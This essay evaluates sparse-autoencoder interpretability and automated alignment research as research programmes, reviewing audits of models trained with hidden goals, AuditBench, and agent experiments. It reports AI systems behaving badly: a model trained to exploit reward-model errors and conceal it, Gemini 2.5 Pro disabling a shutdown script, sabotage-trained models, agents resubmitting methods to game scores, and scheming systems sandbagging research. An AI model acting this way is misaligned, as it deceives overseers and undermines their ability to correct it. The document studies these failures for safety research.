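1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each record x is a list of 3,584 numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, with perhaps 16,000 to a million entries. Researchers call these entries latents.
3. A decoder uses the latents to build a copy of x, written x̂. Training makes the copy accurate while keeping most latents at zero, by minimising something like ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents), where λ sets how much each active latent costs.
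4. A person or a language model looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".
5. Researchers strengthen or suppress the latent and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

The training rewards accurate reconstructions and few active latents. It doesn't measure whether the latents match the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts.

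### The core and its assumptions

The core of the ambitious programme is the claim that a network's behaviour comes from parts people can understand, and that researchers can find nearly all of them. Sparse autoencoders belong to the protective belt. Researchers who rely on them assume that the network represents concepts as directions in its activations, that the sparsest description of those activations identifies the network's own concepts, that the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out nothing important, and that the labels given to features are right even in situations nobody has examined.

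Not all interpretability researchers share this core. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many people had valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and accurate account of the model. He thought they should now change their minds considerably. He himself had treated sparse autoencoders as a clever way of grouping activations, and believed that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already.

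### The prediction that failed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that someone outside the field would care about. They predicted that a probe built from a few of an autoencoder's latents would work better under new conditions than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it has more opportunity to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

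The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Others wrapped a harmful request in a harmless instruction, such as one to count the request's words. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

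The ordinary probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 in the new conditions. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could fit the data and handle fresh examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe in the new conditions, where the team had expected it to do better. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also lost information. When an ordinary probe was trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

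Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal. Better training could fix some of these faults, but if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, the whole approach might be flawed. In hindsight, the team was also much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. If that doubt is justified, a win would have been weak evidence too.

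A reader of the post objected that the comparison was unfair because the ordinary probe learns a human concept from labelled examples, whereas the autoencoder looks for the model's own concepts, which may differ slightly. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. This would be a better test of the ambitious aim, though a developer who wants to block harmful requests needs the human concept.

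Smith and colleagues said that their result alone would not have changed the team's direction. They were also influenced by similar failures elsewhere and by how rarely anyone had found a task on which sparse autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods. They cut back fundamental work on sparse autoencoders and said they might return to it if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems, but did not say how much progress would be enough.

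### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough of the parallel studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and tested whether adding autoencoder-based probes to five standard kinds of probe improved the results. For most of the tests, they picked the best method for each task using one set of data and scored it on another.

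With plenty of clean data, adding the autoencoders made the results slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help under harder conditions, but found no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels or changed prompts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase, so its label was misleading outside the English text.

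The autoencoders seemed to do much better when they combined information from the whole prompt instead of just its last word, which raised their share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share dropped to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, their informal account of the project, says that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger rival method.

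They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be the paper's most important result for Lakatos's test, because more than a year of revisions to the protective belt improved results on the field's own measures without clearly improving performance on an outside task.

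The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors and relied mainly on the same Gemma model and the same public collection of autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues did, however, repeat their main results on a Llama model. Both papers also acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even the model's true concepts might give probes only a small advantage.

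### Discoveries nobody was looking for

The DeepMind team still credits sparse autoencoders with several discoveries. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across latents that respond to people and things the model knows about. Altering these latents made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or refuse questions it could answer. Another group used a closely related tool to find that a model plans ahead. The DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting what to look for, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by collecting examples of it.

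In one of the probing studies, Smith and colleagues noticed an autoencoder latent that responded to question marks, and from it they learned that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose similar faults, so a discovery made with an autoencoder doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary. To show that, people who don't know the answer would have to search for it with different tools.

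### The blinded audit

Anthropic organised such a search, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. They trained it on invented documents about 52 errors made by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it to hide this goal.

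Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The organisers had set the standard for success beforehand. A team had to identify over 90% of the reward-model errors and trace the model's strange habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself to those errors.

| Team | Access | Working time until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 hours, one person |
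| 2 | Model, training data, autoencoders | 31 hours in total |
| 3 | Model and training data, no autoencoders | 10 hours in total |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 hours |

Read alone, the first and last rows overstate interpretability's success, because the teams that succeeded all had the training data. Roughly 450 of its 4.5 million documents revealed the secret, and Team 3 found them without autoencoders in a third of Team 2's time. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. The organisers split it after one member in New York solved the problem before most of the colleagues in California were awake, so the 1.5 hours reflects one person's work. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple semantic search could have reproduced that solution, though autoencoders beat it on some other queries.

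The experiment is still among the best tests the agenda has had, because the auditors were blind and the standard was fixed. It shows that people can find a planted goal when they have the training data. It gives little evidence about how much the autoencoders contributed, and Marks and colleagues warn against confidently comparing techniques on the basis of four teams.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

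In a later and larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

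Using conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target, by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Other tools that use a model's internals helped on the easiest models, where such tools averaged 46.9% against 40.2% for conversation alone, but they made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

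In one favourable case, autoencoders raised the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. With three other tools, the agent found it in 14 or 15 runs, and two of those tools did not use the model's internals.

A defender can blame the agent for making poor use of the tools' clues. In the models that cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The explanation is testable, since a better investigator should gain more from the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the problem may shrink as agents improve. They also note that such narrow training may leave unusually readable traces, which would make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed naturally.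 If so, the tools that read internals did badly under conditions that should have suited them. Others can repeat such comparisons because the models are public. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also released an open copy of the model from the blinded audit in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

### Explanations that fit too easily

Two researchers in the field, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that interpretability relied too heavily on intuition, and that researchers should turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could clearly fail. One of their examples was saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. Other researchers had found in 2018 that some of these maps looked much the same after they replaced the network's learned weights with random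 ones, so those maps were unlikely to explain what the network had learned.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that latents from untrained language models received interpretability scores close to those from trained ones. Untrained models still carry information about the words they receive, so a latent can have a sensible label because of structure in the text. A good label is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

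Several explanations can also fit the same network. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that more than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that more than one algorithm could describe the same part. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. Artificial features may differ from those in a language model, but if autoencoders miss most of the features in such a test, there is little reason to trust them on other networks.

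Interpretability claims can still be falsified. A claim about a latent is risky when it predicts something that would not happen in a random network or that a competing explanation rules out. For example, it might predict how the model will act when the latent is suppressed. The finding about known and unknown people passed such a test.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains a wider change of direction. The team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering because it was disappointed with the progress and because newer models offered better problems to study. It now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal. For example, the North Star might be finding hidden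 goals in future systems, and the proxy might be the blinded audit. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

The team thinks this would have saved it much of 2024. It had been measuring how accurately autoencoders copied activations, but could not say how accurate a copy had to be or what it would be useful for. The team also recalls that it "would certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would make it easier to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but a direction from one pair of prompts worked best. Nobody seems to have recorded that prediction, but the team has little reason to invent one that makes its own earlier work look worse.

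In Lakatos's terms, the team has changed the programme's core and not only its protective belt. It used to claim that researchers can and should find nearly all of a network's parts, and now claims that partial understanding, or simply skill at working with a model's internals, is enough to reduce the danger. The team says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, the traditional name for reverse-engineering networks. In one project it asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, concluded that the instructions had confused the model, and found that the model always complied once the prompt made shutdown the priority. This is good science, but it doesn't support the case that looking inside models is worthwhile, because the researchers never did so.

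The pragmatic version is best described as a new programme. It is also a retreat in one respect, since partial understanding cannot show that a model contains nothing dangerous. The team accepts that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering "in a strictly technical sense", but thinks that AI can go well without it. The new programme does make more claims that could fail soon. For example, few alignment agendas have any stopping rule, but this one gives exploratory projects a fixed period, ideally two weeks, which researchers may extend only once if they have found no proxy task.

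The new rules have two weaknesses. The team allows researchers to choose a proxy task after seeing what they have found, so success on that task may count for little on Worrall's account of novelty. The team also judges a proxy task by whether success would increase confidence in the larger goal, without asking whether failure would lower that confidence, as it must if success is to count as evidence.

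### Replies from defenders of the ambitious aim

Richard Ngo objected to the emphasis on near-term usefulness. He argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely begin with a plan for changing the world, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one before they had a theory. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague of the team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Ngo's account of the history is fair, but it can't help anyone choose between projects, because researchers who discovered nothing could have made the same argument. The DeepMind team agrees that some people should follow their curiosity and says it wants only to change the balance.

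A more technical reply is that the ambitious aim doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that researchers were still finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks work. His examples included networks trained with most of their connections set to zero, which makes them easier to understand. The DeepMind team had acknowledged progress on such networks but saw no sign that training them would become efficient enough for the most capable models. If it does, sparse training would be a productive change to the protective belt. Until then, researchers can't use this approach to explain the models that people use.

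Another commenter questioned the proxies themselves. Today a researcher can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". Future models may resist this trick, so a method that does best on current models may soon stop working. Methods that read a model's internals might then be more valuable than their present scores suggest. This is a good reason to test tools on models trained to resist such tricks. The hardest models in *AuditBench* are a first step towards this, and so far methods that read internals have not outperformed other methods on them.

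### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Few leaders of an agenda have committed themselves so publicly, and the goal is close to being a crux.

| Part of a crux | What the aim provides |
|---|---|
| Observation | Interpretability detects problems in models, but the aim does not list the problems or say whether other tools may help |
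| Threshold | "Reliably" and "most", without figures or a limit on false alarms |
| Date | 2027, which could mean the beginning or the end of the year |
| Judge | None |
| Consequence | None for believing less in interpretability if the aim fails |

It is hard to measure whether auditors have found "most" of a real model's problems, because nobody knows how many it has. They can calculate a percentage only when someone else has planted the problems and kept a list, as in the two auditing experiments, and planted problems may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Anthropic has since made three more test cases by training models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. It describes these models as "overt" because it did not train them to hide the sabotage, so catching them would be a minimum requirement.

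By October 2026, the public evidence was well short of the aim. The three best tools in *AuditBench* did not use internals. The third found 51.6% of the planted behaviours, and every tool that did use internals found less than that, even though the agent had ten guesses each time and no penalty for wrong ones. Anthropic's staff had better access and stronger models than this agent, and up to 15 months remained. But unless the company says what would count as success, it could claim success in 2027 by citing a few impressive audits, and its critics could call the same audits a failure.

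### Both verdicts

The case for calling the ambitious programme degenerating rests mostly on sparse autoencoders, its main tool. Researchers improved them on measures they had chosen themselves, while performance on outside tasks hardly changed. The clearest novel prediction failed, and a simpler method did better. Defenders explained the failure afterwards by doubting that the prediction had followed from the theory. When researchers did report advantages, these often disappeared under stronger comparisons.

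In the programme's favour, autoencoders led researchers to findings that nobody had predicted, and some of these held up in experiments on the model. People who had spent years on autoencoders designed the hardest tests of them, published the failures and changed what they worked on, which is how Lakatos hoped scientists would treat a programme's record. The programme's core could also survive without autoencoders. Interpretability is young, and researchers have worked on autoencoders for only three years, while Prout's supporters had to wait a century.

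The first case is stronger for sparse autoencoders as a route to complete understanding, and present evidence justifies calling that route "degenerating". The label is too harsh for the modest programme, which has had a real success with an ordinary probe that almost perfectly detects harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks. This result surprised the people who built the probe. But the modest programme lacks evidence that its methods will carry over to more capable models or beat tools that only prompt the model.

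### Illustrative cruxes

The three cruxes below are invented. In each, a funder starts out 50% confident that the programme is sound. The first crux applies to the modest programme and the other two to the ambitious one.

The first crux compares audits with and without access to internals. An outside institute uses secret training methods to plant a different hidden goal in each of 200 models, and leaves another 200 unmodified. Two groups of equally capable agents investigate the models, but only one group may use internals. The programme passes if, by the end of 2027, the group with access finds at least 10 percentage points more of the goals than the other group, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the unmodified models. If the funder expects a sound programme to pass 70% of the time and an unsound one 20%, a pass raises its credence that the programme is sound from 50% to 78%, and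 a failure lowers it to 27%. Supporters may object that planted goals are unlike natural ones. They should say before the test whether that makes the goals easier or harder to find, because critics will discount a pass on the grounds that planting leaves readable traces.

The second test uses the reader's suggestion of predicting behaviour. By the end of 2028, one group of researchers studies a model's internals and another studies only its answers. Both then predict what the model will do in 1,000 new situations chosen by an independent judge. The programme passes if the first group makes at least a quarter fewer errors. If the estimated chances of a pass are 50% and 10%, a pass raises the funder's confidence to 83% and a failure lowers it to 36%. The chances are low because people can already predict a model's behaviour well from its answers, and supporters would have to accept these estimates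 beforehand.

The third test requires a complete explanation of very small models. *AlgZoo*, a collection from January 2026, contains uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with about nine billion in Gemma 2 9B. Researchers would choose ten of these models and explain each on a single page by the end of 2027. A programmer who has never seen the models would then write a program from each page, and at least eight of the ten programs would have to match their model on 99% of new inputs, including its mistakes. The funder thinks a sound ambitious programme would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one 40%, so a pass would raise the funder's credence that the programme is sound from 50% to only 67%, while a failure would lower it to 25%. A critic can say that success on a tiny network reveals little about a large one. A supporter who rejects the test would have to explain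 why they expect a method that fails on 1,500 parameters to work on billions.

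## Automated alignment research judged as a research programme

When progress is slow, supporters of debate and supporters of interpretability can both hope that AI systems will finish the work. Automated alignment research turns this hope into a separate agenda, in which AI systems help align their successors.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the best-known version of this agenda. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would train this researcher using scalable oversight, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the checks caught them. The agenda therefore relies on the other two agendas for its checks and shares their weaknesses.

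Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", borrowing Leike's use of the business term "minimum viable product". It would safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it may be possible even if people can't build an aligned superintelligence without help. This is a good reason to try to build an alignment MVP first, but it doesn't show that people can build either system. Carlsmith accepts that even an alignment MVP may be too hard to build, and that research at the level of top experts may not be enough to align a superintelligence.

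### The core and its assumptions

The hard core is the claim that people can evaluate an AI system's alignment research before they have to rely on it. Many pessimists also expect AI systems to become able to do the research, so that claim is not part of the core. Carlsmith expects that any AI that could escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. Impressive research by AI systems is therefore nearly as likely if the agenda is unsound as if it is sound, so it supports the agenda only if someone also shows that the evaluation worked.

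The protective belt includes at least four assumptions:

- An AI system that does good research where people can check it will also do good research where they can't.
- People can build the first trustworthy AI researcher using mostly research they can check.
- Their checks will catch a system that deliberately sabotages its work.
- Alignment research will speed up at least as much as the research that makes AI more capable.

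The second assumption depends on what kind of research is needed. Some alignment research can be scored, for example by how often a model lies on a benchmark. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where another experiment can settle a disputed interpretation. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual. It includes judging whether a safety case covers every serious risk, and criticising methods that nobody can test yet. People evaluate this work by thinking and arguing about it, as philosophers do, and they often fail to agree.

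Carlsmith hopes that automated researchers will do the experimental work first and use it to improve the tools for checking conceptual work. But if building the first trustworthy automated researcher takes more conceptual work than people can manage, they would need help from an AI researcher they had no reason to trust yet. He is cautiously optimistic that people can manage the work, but that judgement is hard to test because it is itself conceptual.

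Even when research can be scored, someone has to choose how to score it. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work for the purposes of automation.

### Poor work and sabotage

Carlsmith separates two reasons why a capable AI system might produce bad research. It may tell researchers what they want to hear, exploit a flaw in how they score its work, or produce something they don't know how to assess, all without working against anyone. A scheming system may instead plant errors or sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work than it could.

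Reviewers can estimate how many accidental errors they miss by rechecking a sample of the work more thoroughly. If the second check finds 20 errors and the first caught 18 of them, the reviewers miss at least 10%. They can't estimate how much sabotage they miss this way, because a saboteur would choose the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss.

People can also judge research by how it was produced. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a reader who can't follow the mathematics in a string theory textbook can still take some confidence in its accuracy from knowing that professors wrote it. Scientists rely on this kind of evidence with colleagues because they usually believe their colleagues are trying to do good work. They have less reason to believe this of an AI system, so they must either depend more on reading the research itself or study the system with behavioural tests and interpretability,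 though a scheming system might make those results misleading too.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that only some failures are visible. If people and agents can't find a way to align the next system, they will know it and can stop. But if the research contains serious errors that nobody notices, they will wrongly believe they have succeeded. They would therefore see a confident report that the next system is safe whether the agenda had worked or had failed in the most dangerous way.

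### OpenAI's dated targets

OpenAI has set three dates for the agenda, more than most alignment agendas have. It announced the first in 2023. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the other two in autumn 2025, when The Information reported them.

| Target | Due | Subject | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Alignment | The machine learning and safety community |
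| An automated research intern | September 2026 | AI research in general | OpenAI |
| An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | AI research in general, including alignment | None named |

The judge in the first row comes from a footnote in which OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes convincing that community that it has been solved. This standard is vague, but harder to meet than if OpenAI judged its own success. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, so it isn't clear who would answer for a missed deadline.

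On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the second target "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with the definition because it includes human direction. But OpenAI itself set the goal, explained what it meant and judged whether it had been met.

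OpenAI argues in a post that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Its evidence does little to support this for the hardest alignment work, because the company calculated success rates only for tasks whose true outcome it could establish. The post was published less than a year before the 2023 target falls due, and in it OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI systems that build their own aligned successors.

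### Ten failures that have a score

The strongest evidence for the agenda is the follow-up to Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

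1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, and the system freezes the paper before the agent sees any result.
3. A monitor checks the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks.

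The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, much like the "performance gap recovered" in the earlier experiment. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is about 0.29, and it is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

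Chen and colleagues chose the main test in advance. For each fault, they held back a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had no effect and each had an even chance of beating the untrained model, all ten would do so about once in a thousand attempts. The improvements also appeared on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI conducts conversations meant to elicit bad behaviour.

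The judges were rule-based programs and AI models that graded answers. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgement, could determine whether a fix worked. That choice makes the result more trustworthy but leaves the agenda's core claim untested. The paper's title limits the finding to "well-characterized" failures. The title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits that limit, although the text calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

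The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven faults for which people had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing a score, and the agents' score was the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

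Some agents tried to exploit the same kind of luck. A second monitor, which read the records afterwards, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these 39 attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

One smaller experiment came closer to the agenda's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also been trying to raise the model's score on this audit, so the audit, unlike the hidden benchmarks, was not an independent test.

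### Two papers that failed review

Agents did much worse when they had no score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data meets data unlike what it has seen before. Agents running Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two submissions gave one result a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

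The agents did all the engineering with very little help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests, and wrote up weak negative results. A reviewing agent never accepted their drafts, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same faults.

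The researchers chose the judges and the standard of a leading conference beforehand, and twelve collaborators recorded predictions. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were not a great surprise. The agents' engineering was more surprising, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

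Two papers are a small sample, and neither was about aligning a more capable system. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a bias they disclose. Still, grades of 1 and 2 are low enough that blind reviewers would probably have reached the same verdict.

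The agents failed, and the expert judges could see what was missing because they had worked on the same questions for months. Nobody will have that advantage when judging research on how to align a system more capable than any that exists. AI reviewers raised many of the experts' criticisms, which is encouraging for the core claim. But both papers were poor, so the result doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

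### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

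Anthropic did the rating itself, using its own models and internal records that included Slack messages. The index describes a trend and doesn't test a prediction, so there was no success criterion to set in advance. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics. That would help, because evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

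The index measures how much research of every kind Claude leads, not whether the conclusions are right. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Safety research may need less computing power than other research, as Anthropic points out, so these figures could understate how much of it is done. But if most of the work Claude leads makes models more capable, a rising index means developers will need alignment methods sooner, without showing that those methods will be ready.

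### Leaving the rest to better systems

The 2023 AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* describes OpenAI's plan as building a trustworthy alignment researcher "and then using it to solve the rest of the problem". "The rest" can include anything people have not yet solved. If today's agents have poor research judgement, supporters can say that next year's will have better judgement, and if nobody can check next year's agents, they can say that the following year's will help. Supporters can therefore keep postponing a test of the agenda, because the systems meant to solve the remaining problems are ones it has yet to produce.

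Deferral is reasonable when supporters name the missing ability, explain why a particular future system should have it, and say how people will check before they rely on that system. For example, they could answer Kirgis and colleagues' result by predicting that newer models won't give up good hypotheses so early. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test later models, and Zvi's *AI #195* lists two released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders need access to run such tests. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

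Deferring work to a named future AI system is degenerating when that system arrives without the expected ability and supporters simply name the next one. Deferring the checking itself is circular from the start, because a better AI can't establish that an automated researcher is trustworthy unless people already have some reason to trust the better AI. At least the first checks must therefore work without relying on any AI system's judgement, for example by using problems whose answers people already know.

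A long series of handovers also needs each one to be very reliable. If every generation has a probability q of aligning the next correctly, then

P(all n handovers succeed) = qⁿ.

If each handover succeeds with probability q = 0.95, ten in a row all succeed about 60% of the time. Supporters may reply that q will rise, because each generation does better research than the last. Critics expect it to fall as people lose the ability to check the work. They could settle part of this disagreement by measuring q over the first few handovers, while people can still find the mistakes.

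Deferral also uses up time. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes. Anyone who leaves a problem to future systems should therefore say what developers must not build until those systems have solved it. Carlsmith largely accepts this, since he thinks restraint in developing more capable AI remains extremely important.

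### Progress on the easier half

The case for calling the agenda progressive is that its experiments have improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on one problem, and their best method showed no significant benefit on a much larger model. By August, agents had worked on ten problems, and their methods passed tests that included hidden benchmarks and larger models. Each extension could have failed, so the results are both theoretical and empirical progress in Lakatos's sense.

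A critic can reply that researchers chose these problems because the results could be scored, while the core claim matters most for research whose results can't be. OpenAI's targets have also moved from aligning superintelligence to automating AI research in general. The company might say that the later targets were never meant to replace the first. But if it counted meeting them as progress on alignment, it would have replaced a demanding prediction with much weaker tests of whether the agenda works.

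Automated alignment research is progressive as a way of fixing faults that people can already measure, but it is mostly untested as a plan for aligning more capable successors. Calling that plan "degenerating" would be premature because nearly all the evidence is less than a year old. The label would become fair if AI systems were doing most AI research by March 2028 and supporters still had no success on problems that have no score for measuring progress.

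### Cruxes for automated research

These three cruxes are illustrations with invented numbers. In each, a funder starts out 50% confident that the agenda is sound.

The first test concerns problems whose answers cannot be scored automatically. An outside institute collects 100 unpublished pieces of conceptual alignment research, such as safety cases and critiques of proposed methods. Half contain a serious flaw that their authors discovered later and disclosed only to the institute. Reviewers who don't know which pieces are flawed get a week for each one and any help from AI systems that supporters choose, including debates. The agenda passes if, by the end of 2027, the reviewers reject at least 80% of the flawed pieces and at most 20% of the sound ones. If the funder expects a pass 65% of the time when the agenda is sound and 15% when it isn't, a pass raises the funder's confidence to 81%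 and a failure lowers it to 29%. Supporters who think a week is too short should name a longer period before the test. Critics will rightly say that the institute can include only flaws that somebody eventually found, while the most dangerous ones are those that nobody finds, which is one reason a pass shouldn't raise confidence further.

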